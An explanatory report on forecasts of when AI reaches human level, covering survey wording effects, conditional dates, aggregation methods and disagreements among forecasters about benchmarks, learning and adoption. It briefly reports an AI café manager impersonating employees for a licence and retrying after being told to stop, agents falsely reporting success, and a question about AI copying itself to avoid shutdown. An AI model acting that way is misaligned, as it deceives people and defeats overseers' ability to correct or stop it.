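| Survey | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
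| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023 Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and analysed 1,714 answers about tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and 774 about occupations (full automation of labour, or FAOL). With groups that large, the gap between the two forecasts can't be due to one group happening to be more optimistic. The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Tom Adamczewski reanalysed for AI Impacts. Among people asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

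Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out two other differences between the questions. The first is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This can't explain much, because if it were the only difference, respondents would have to think a disruption bad enough to stop AI was about 93% likely within 20 years (1 − 2/30).

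The second difference is a more promising explanation. The occupation group first had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just thought about the hardest jobs to automate when they reached the main question, while the HLMI group had not. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Researchers could test this explanation by giving half the occupation group the main question first.

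Sarma and colleagues suggest another explanation, that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions contradict this ("Think feasibility, not adoption"), but some respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. People asked for probabilities about occupations gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the median respondent gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. The 50% year for that half of the group therefore depends on extrapolating a curve far beyond the years most of them were asked about. For people asked to name years, the median answers were 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations, a gap of 50 years instead of 69.

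Articles that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that date and the later one for occupations, and 13 gave neither.

### Asking for a year or a probability

In both groups, half the respondents named years and the other half gave probabilities. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, then 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057, then 34 years away.

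The raw medians are just as inconsistent. People who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while those who gave probabilities gave a median chance of 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

Forecasts for shop work, which is closer to an everyday task, also differed depending on how the question was asked. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 was 50%. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

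The numbers in a question may influence the answers. People asked how likely AI is to do a task within 10, 20 and 40 years may assume they should think in decades, while people asked to name the year when the chance reaches 10% probably start near the present. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research, so they averaged the results from both versions.

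Averaging the answers to the two versions of the question affects how accurate the forecasts for everyday tasks appear. In the 2016 data, asking for years shortened a person's expected wait for HLMI by about 29%, after allowing for region, seniority and other differences. If the same ratio applied to a task with a combined forecast of eight years, such as translation, the two versions would have given about 7 and 9.5 years.

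AI did most of the text and speech tasks two to four years earlier than forecast. Asking only for years would have reduced those errors by about a year, and asking only for probabilities would have increased them by about a year and a half. Some of the researchers' apparent caution about everyday tasks may therefore come from the survey's design.

### Different definitions of AGI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). On 26 July 2026, its question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question had more than 1,700 forecasters. The table compares these forecasts with the surveys of researchers and with LEAP, the expert panel.

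| Forecast | What AI has to do | Includes physical work? | Latest 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | No | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, solves programming problems and assembles a model car | Yes | 2032 |
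| AI Impacts, HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | 2042 (December 2024 survey) |
| LEAP, AGI | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | 2116 (2023 survey) |

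The two Metaculus questions probably attract many of the same people, so the four-year gap between their forecasts is mostly the extra time forecasters allow for the harder tests and the model car. Neither question requires the system to use a website, so an AI could meet both definitions and still be unable to buy a plane ticket. AGI as LEAP defines it would have to do most of a travel agent's work.

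LEAP's date for AGI is hard to reconcile with the researchers' date for HLMI. LEAP's standard is stricter in one respect, because it compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals, but it leaves out physical work and lets the AI fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. On balance it looks easier to meet than HLMI, so it should come first. Yet LEAP's experts gave 2050, while researchers gave 2047 for HLMI in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary adds to the confusion by describing LEAP's standard as "top human performance".

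People do give different dates for different definitions when they see several of them together. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the 2018 conference survey, the same respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid for. Their median estimates for a 50% chance of reaching each level were 10, 25 and 50 years away, respectively.

The questions came on consecutive pages in ascending order of strictness, which would encourage people to give a later date each time. When different people each see only one definition, its strictness can make little difference to their forecasts. The AI researchers Toby Walsh surveyed gave 2061 for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' respondents had given the same year for the much harder standard of every task. People who see a single definition may largely be answering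 a vaguer question about when human-level AI will arrive.

This also fits the result for occupations, since that group gave dates for a series of jobs before answering the final question. Adjusting published dates for differences in definitions, such as by adding ten years for physical work, could therefore make a comparison worse.

### Dates with a condition attached

The LEAP date of 2050 comes from a two-part question. Experts first gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. They then said when they expected it, assuming it would exist by then, and their medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Reading 2050 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance overall ignores the 20% chance that it won't exist before 2100.

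To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

chance by year *t* = 0.8 × chance by year *t* if AGI arrives before 2100

For the result to be 50%, the second probability has to be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the unconditional 50% year is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or 2057. By the same method, the unconditional 25% year is about 2042. The condition changes early dates less because they are further from the part of the distribution it removes.

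The 2057 figure is only approximate, because the median chance and the median date may come from different people. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 100% chance and a conditional date of 2040, a second gives 80% and 2060, and a third gives 40% and 2050. Their medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. The second expert's unconditional 50% year is later than 2060, and the third doesn't reach 50% before 2100, so the median of the three unconditional dates is later than 2060. Other combinations with the same medians would give an earlier date. The institute could calculate the right figure by converting each person's answers to an unconditional date before taking the median.

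LEAP also asked when more than half of its panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years should answer 2050. The same problem affected LEAP's question about "rapid" AI progress. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since reworded those results.

The HLMI date is also conditional on science continuing without disruption. The survey had no question about how likely respondents thought a disruption was, so nobody can remove that condition from the published results.

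### Who answers

Groups of researchers differed most in 2016, when respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those with one from North America expected it in 74. After adjustment for other characteristics, the North Americans' expected wait was nearly three times as long. The two groups nearly agreed about the automation of truck driving, a nearer and more specific event, which they expected in 10.2 and 10.6 years.

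In 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents. This comparison group is broader than North America alone, so the regional difference may have shrunk less than it appears.

The 2018 survey recorded where people lived instead of where they had studied. It found few clear regional effects, though the estimates from residents of Asia were later than those from residents of North America in all five scenarios. The 2016 pattern may be unreliable, or it may have something to do with education, since many of the 2016 respondents with Asian degrees had moved elsewhere.

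In 2018, forecasts depended more on which conference the respondents attended. People at a Prague meeting on human-level AI, which included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, expected AI to do 90% or 99% of paid tasks within roughly half as many years as people at two general AI conferences did. This is unsurprising, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to attend a conference about it. The Prague group made up only 45 of the 164 people who finished the survey, but a survey of that group alone would have produced a much earlier date.

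Recruiting from a wider range of mainstream venues made little difference to forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The dates from the original two conferences and from the venues added in 2023 were only about three months apart, though for occupations the gap was about six years.

Low response rates are a bigger worry, since about 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted that year didn't take part. Grace and colleagues compared samples of both groups and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Highly cited researchers were also underrepresented. But neither seniority nor citations significantly affected the HLMI dates people gave, so correcting for them would change little. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. These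 checks can't rule out that people at the few leading AI companies, a small part of industry, hold quite different views.

### Turning many answers into one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can always match two of the points but often misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

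Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the gamma curve fits were extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group's forecast barely changed because the individual errors had mostly cancelled out.

How the curves are combined matters more. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If three people give an event a 2%, 5% and 80% chance by 2040, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. If they give it a 30%, 95% and 98% chance by 2100, the mean is 74% and the median is 95%. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain about the date.

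| Question and method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 50% year for tasks moves from 2047 to 2073 in the combined forecast, mostly because the question about occupations is given equal weight. Adamczewski's new method of averaging changed the 50% years very little when he applied it to each question separately. It has more effect on the 20% and 80% years.

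Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is much more confident about showing how far respondents disagree. A quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

### Which of these matter most

These effects overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake, but their sizes can be compared.

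| Change | Evidence | Effect on the 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task | Random groups, 2023 | 69 years later |
| 99% of tasks instead of 90% | Same people, 2018 | 25 years later |
| Giving a probability instead of naming a year | Random groups, 2023 | 17 years later |
| First degree outside Asia instead of in Asia | Groups within one survey, 2023 | 11 years later |
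| No condition instead of "if before 2100" | Calculation from LEAP medians, 2026 | About 7 years later |
| Flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Reanalysis of the 2023 survey | Almost none |

The first and third rows are the best evidence because respondents were randomly assigned their questions. So when two surveys of mainstream AI researchers disagree by 20 years, it makes sense to check the wording first. The 18-year gap between LEAP's forecast for AGI and Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system is harder to explain, because the questions and the people both differ and nobody has asked either group the other's question.

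Wording explains much less of the disagreement within a survey. Everyone who named a 50% year for HLMI in 2023 had read the same question, yet the middle 70% of their answers ranged from 2030 to 2073. Respondents' backgrounds probably don't explain much of it either. In the 2018 survey, job, region, conference and gender together accounted for only 6 to 16% of the variation in people's 50% years, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of the rest is surely guesswork and round numbers. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

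## What do forecasters with short and long timelines disagree about?

Forecasters who expect human-level AI within a few years and those who expect it in several decades make similar predictions about the next year or two. They disagree about how well test scores measure AI's ability to do useful work, whether AI has to learn on the job as people do, whether AI will speed up AI research, and how quickly organisations adopt AI that works. Many of them shortened their timelines in 2026, but the year's evidence didn't settle any of these disagreements.

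### What test scores are worth

Epoch AI uses Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, as an example of how forecasters can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. At the time, Lifland gave a 50% chance of AGI by around 2031, while Erdil had argued publicly that it was several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores wouldn't show which of them is right.

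Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, two prominent critics of short timelines, have the same kind of disagreement with the *AI 2027* team. In a joint statement published in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best human experts on every benchmark in the reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think such scores would make software engineers easy to replace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agreed that benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness, but thought they did so by less than Narayanan and Kapoor believed. The team considers some tests, such as the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, important evidence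 of how soon AI could automate AI research.

In 2026, AI did far better on well-specified tasks than on open-ended ones. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compared several tests in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), which is the source of the results below.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Separate, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
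| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, when a good human player could probably make over $60,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable 5 completed everything in a task about 3% of the time |
| Andon Labs' café | Run a real café in Stockholm | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

The GDPval result probably overstates AI's ability somewhat, because AI models also graded the answers. The café's two months of losses don't show that AI is much worse at running a café than a typical owner, because most new cafés run by people fail too. But some of the AI manager's mistakes were unusual. It bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after someone told it to stop, it tried again under another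 employee's name.

A year earlier, the best models had finished the vending-machine game with about $1,000. If their earnings kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach the human figure in about nine months. But the human figure is the developers' guess, and progress in one game isn't enough to tell whether AI is catching up on open-ended work in general. Wiblin considers that question one of the most important for forecasting AI's effects and knows of no test that could answer it.

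Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, attributes much of the difference to how easily an AI system can check its own work. If a program is easy to test, the AI can write tests, run its code against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. It can make many bad decisions and still finish. Bad decisions are more likely to stay in when checking the work takes judgment.

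Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for AI agents, then had them build two large, easily tested programs. He estimated that they did three to twelve months of useful work on each, but made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on a research task that required good ideas. He didn't disclose the tasks, so other people can't check these estimates.

He also estimated how AI's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, varies with the kind of software task. He thought it was around 20 times as long as on METR's tests for easily checked tasks that need few new ideas, but only a third to half as long for typical tasks inside AI companies. So a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests might have a horizon of 240 hours on the first kind of task and four to six hours on the second. Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones can both find support in these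 estimates.

Errands don't fit neatly into either category, because a purchase is easy to check but often hard to undo.

Much of the disagreement exists because no one outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves AI at everything else. Wiblin argues that more of the same training might be enough to reach human level if the improvement is large. If it is small, AI could become a superhuman programmer and still be bad at running a café.

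### Learning on the job

In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives another reason for doubting that AI will soon replace employees. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they get better at the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated them five out of ten. A human editor might start no better but would improve over the following months by noticing what worked. A model could learn his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

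Users can give a model written notes about its mistakes, but Patel thinks much of what people learn at work is hard to write down. He compares giving a model notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving instructions for the next. He therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had told him that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case.

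He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying below the essay, gave the end of 2028. This was their only serious disagreement, as they roughly agreed on 2028 for tax returns. Kokotajlo expected that once AI surpassed the best human programmers, it would speed up research enough for advances that might otherwise have come in 2032 to arrive later in 2028. He also expected a crude version of this learning first, with companies retraining a model weekly, and eventually daily, partly on records of its work.

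Greenblatt, in another reply, thought the gap between AI and people was one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. AI is worse at judging its own results and needs many more examples, but it is improving at both. He thought some extra training would probably fix Patel's transcript and clip problems, but companies hadn't made this easy to do. In most other work, he thought AI was held back by something other than a lack of experience on the job. For example, agents in 2025 failed at three-hour programming tasks because they got confused, which more experience wouldn't necessarily have fixed.

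AI still learns far less efficiently than people do. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs around 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ for a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would be vastly superhuman after that much training. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn that efficiently, by making up for slow learning with far more practice. But the year by which he gave dramatic change a 50% chance was also around 2032, so a forecaster can reject Patel's argument about learning without accepting Kokotajlo's date.

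The evidence since then counts against a strong version of Patel's argument. Wiblin recalls that in late 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would need continual learning, or some other major advance, before they could do significant work. Claude Opus 4.5 then came out, and programmers began giving it whole projects, although Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning. But Patel's 2032 forecast is about AI that improves over six months as an employee does, and completing projects doesn't show that ability.

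Learning on the job probably matters less for most errands than for video editing. For example, a traveller's passport number, seat preference and dislike of early flights fit in a short note.

### Whether AI will speed up AI research

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone that it calls the Automated Coder. This is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate when it will arrive. Let *U* be how many times faster programmers at these companies work with AI than without it, so that the gain from AI is *U* − 1. If this gain doubles every *d* months, then

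months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* at the milestone − 1) / (*U* now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. These estimates put the milestone about 21 months away (5 × log₂ 19), in May 2028. The other rows in the table use the same milestone but different estimates of the current speed-up.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
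|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic employees' survey answers from April | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Upper end of METR's study of programmers | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | Lower end of the same study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo suspected that Anthropic's employees overestimated their speed-up. METR thought its numbers were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Yet using the lowest estimate in the table delays the predicted milestone by only two years. People who expect AGI in several decades can accept that AI is helping programmers now, but they must reject either the claim that the gain will keep doubling or the claim that automating programming would lead quickly to AGI.

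There are good reasons to doubt both. If the doubling time were 12 months instead of five, Kokotajlo's other numbers would give late 2030. Programming is also only part of AI research, which requires deciding what to try and running experiments on expensive chips. If a company replaced its staff with AI, it would have many more researchers waiting for the same chips. Wiblin thinks this might only double the pace of research at Anthropic, or might increase it 10 or 20 times. He points out that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically faster progress.

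Anthropic has published the most data on this, which Wiblin reviews. Claude was writing 80% of the company's merged code by mid-2026, and each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. But more code doesn't mean proportionally faster research. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic employees reported speed-ups of only 20 to 40% in 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

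Anthropic also tested whether its model Mythos could choose research directions. Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time when researchers thought they had gone the wrong way, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. The 20% figure is more relevant to whether AI could replace good researchers, though both figures rely on AI to judge which direction was better.

A more direct test is whether Anthropic's models improved faster once its staff had Mythos to help them. By the company's own index, Mythos represented about six months' progress in three months. Over the next two months, while staff used it heavily, progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being a much larger model. Two months is a short test, but a strong feedback loop should have produced faster progress than the earlier trend.

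Anthropic's forecast requires a much stronger feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research. In March 2025 the company said it expected AI that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He calculated that for the forecast to come true, AI would probably have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold speedup is far behind that schedule. Greenblatt had expected roughly that speedup in early 2027, so if Kokotajlo is right, Greenblatt's forecast was several months too late.

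### How quickly organisations adopt what works

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect long delays even if research sped up. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy gradually. They expect the main limit on AI's effects to be how fast people and organisations adopt it. They also think AI can become fully general only through feedback from real-world use, so slow adoption would hold back the technology as well.

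AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be adopted slowly and that there are strict "speed limits" on progress. In the joint statement, however, the *AI 2027* team accepts that adoption will be fairly gradual for now, as industries hand over tasks once they trust AI to do them. The team expects this to change with what the statement calls strong AGI, which could learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people. Such a system could take on a new task as readily as a new employee, so companies would presumably need to reorganise less to use it.

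AI companies' sales are the best evidence for fast adoption. Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months before July 2026. Even the unusually optimistic respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated revenue for 2025. But much of the growth came from programming, where people can start using a tool without asking permission and can test its output. Over the same period, few people took up agents that shop or book travel. Adoption can evidently be very fast for some tasks and slow for others, and neither side's general rule accounts for both.

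Forecasters with short and long timelines hardly disagree about everyday tasks this decade. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The same goes for shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings. Their standard for reliability is high, so an agent could book most flights correctly in 2029 and still not meet it. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to London by accident, while an AI agent might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and still report success.

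They disagree about what happens after that. The *AI 2027* team thinks it plausible that developers will fix these failures within five years and probable that they will within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since shortened their timelines, so they may no longer agree with parts of it, such as the prediction that the world will probably look much the same in early 2029.

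AI personal assistants may provide an earlier test. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The assistants on sale in 2025 didn't meet that standard, and agents still failed most of the everyday online tasks in the spring 2026 tests.

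### Longer timelines in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

Forecasters who publish short timelines often revise them. Strong AGI and the Automated Coder are different milestones, so only the two dates within each row of the table are comparable.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% year for strong AGI | 2028 | 2030 | April to November 2025 |
| Lifland | 50% year for strong AGI | 2031 | 2035 | April to November 2025 |
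| Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027* | 50% year for strong AGI | 2031 | 2033 | April to November 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% date for the Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Lifland | 50% date for the Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% | Early 2026 |

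The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts in 2025, partly because of events and partly because it improved its forecasting model. AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers had even taken longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Wiblin remembers a wider change of mood that autumn, when agents seemed too unreliable to use and GPT-5 disappointed the public, although its performance fit the existing trend.

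The trend toward later dates reversed within about two months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the earlier dates mainly to faster progress in programming. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3), roughly a third of the total shift. The rest of the shift is based more on measurements, such as results for new models.

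Greenblatt had expected AI's horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it turned out to be about 20 times. Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year for several reasons, including useful agents arriving earlier than he expected, rising revenue and Anthropic's reports of faster research. AI's poor performance on open-ended work was the only evidence he thought pointed to a later date.

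By August, AI Futures Project's timelines had become slightly shorter again. It estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, compared with about 65% in its review of 2025. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because the later one leaves out some old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also found that three methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is only limited support for those dates, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

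Small changes in the evidence can move these dates a long way. Patel points out that AI companies have been increasing the computing used for training more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold every five years, and that they can't keep this up beyond 2030. If progress then slows to half its current speed, a forecaster who learns that AGI needs one more year of progress at today's pace than expected will push back a date of 2028 by one year, but a date of 2031 by two. This may partly explain why Lifland's date moved by four years in 2025 and Kokotajlo's by only two.

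Some of the movement in forecasts also comes from people's unstable judgment. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers more closely and decided he was pretty close to Lifland.

### Whether discussion brings forecasters together

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would help. It chose participants who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI, recruiting 11 who were worried and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group,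 in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mainly asked participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

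Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The groups and the researchers suggested about 250 questions that might matter. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were expected to close even less.

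The study's findings on dates don't show whether discussion brings timelines closer together, because the researchers chose participants for their views on risk and tracked how those views changed. The groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%.

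The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have that much influence, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people even after AI could do most mental work.
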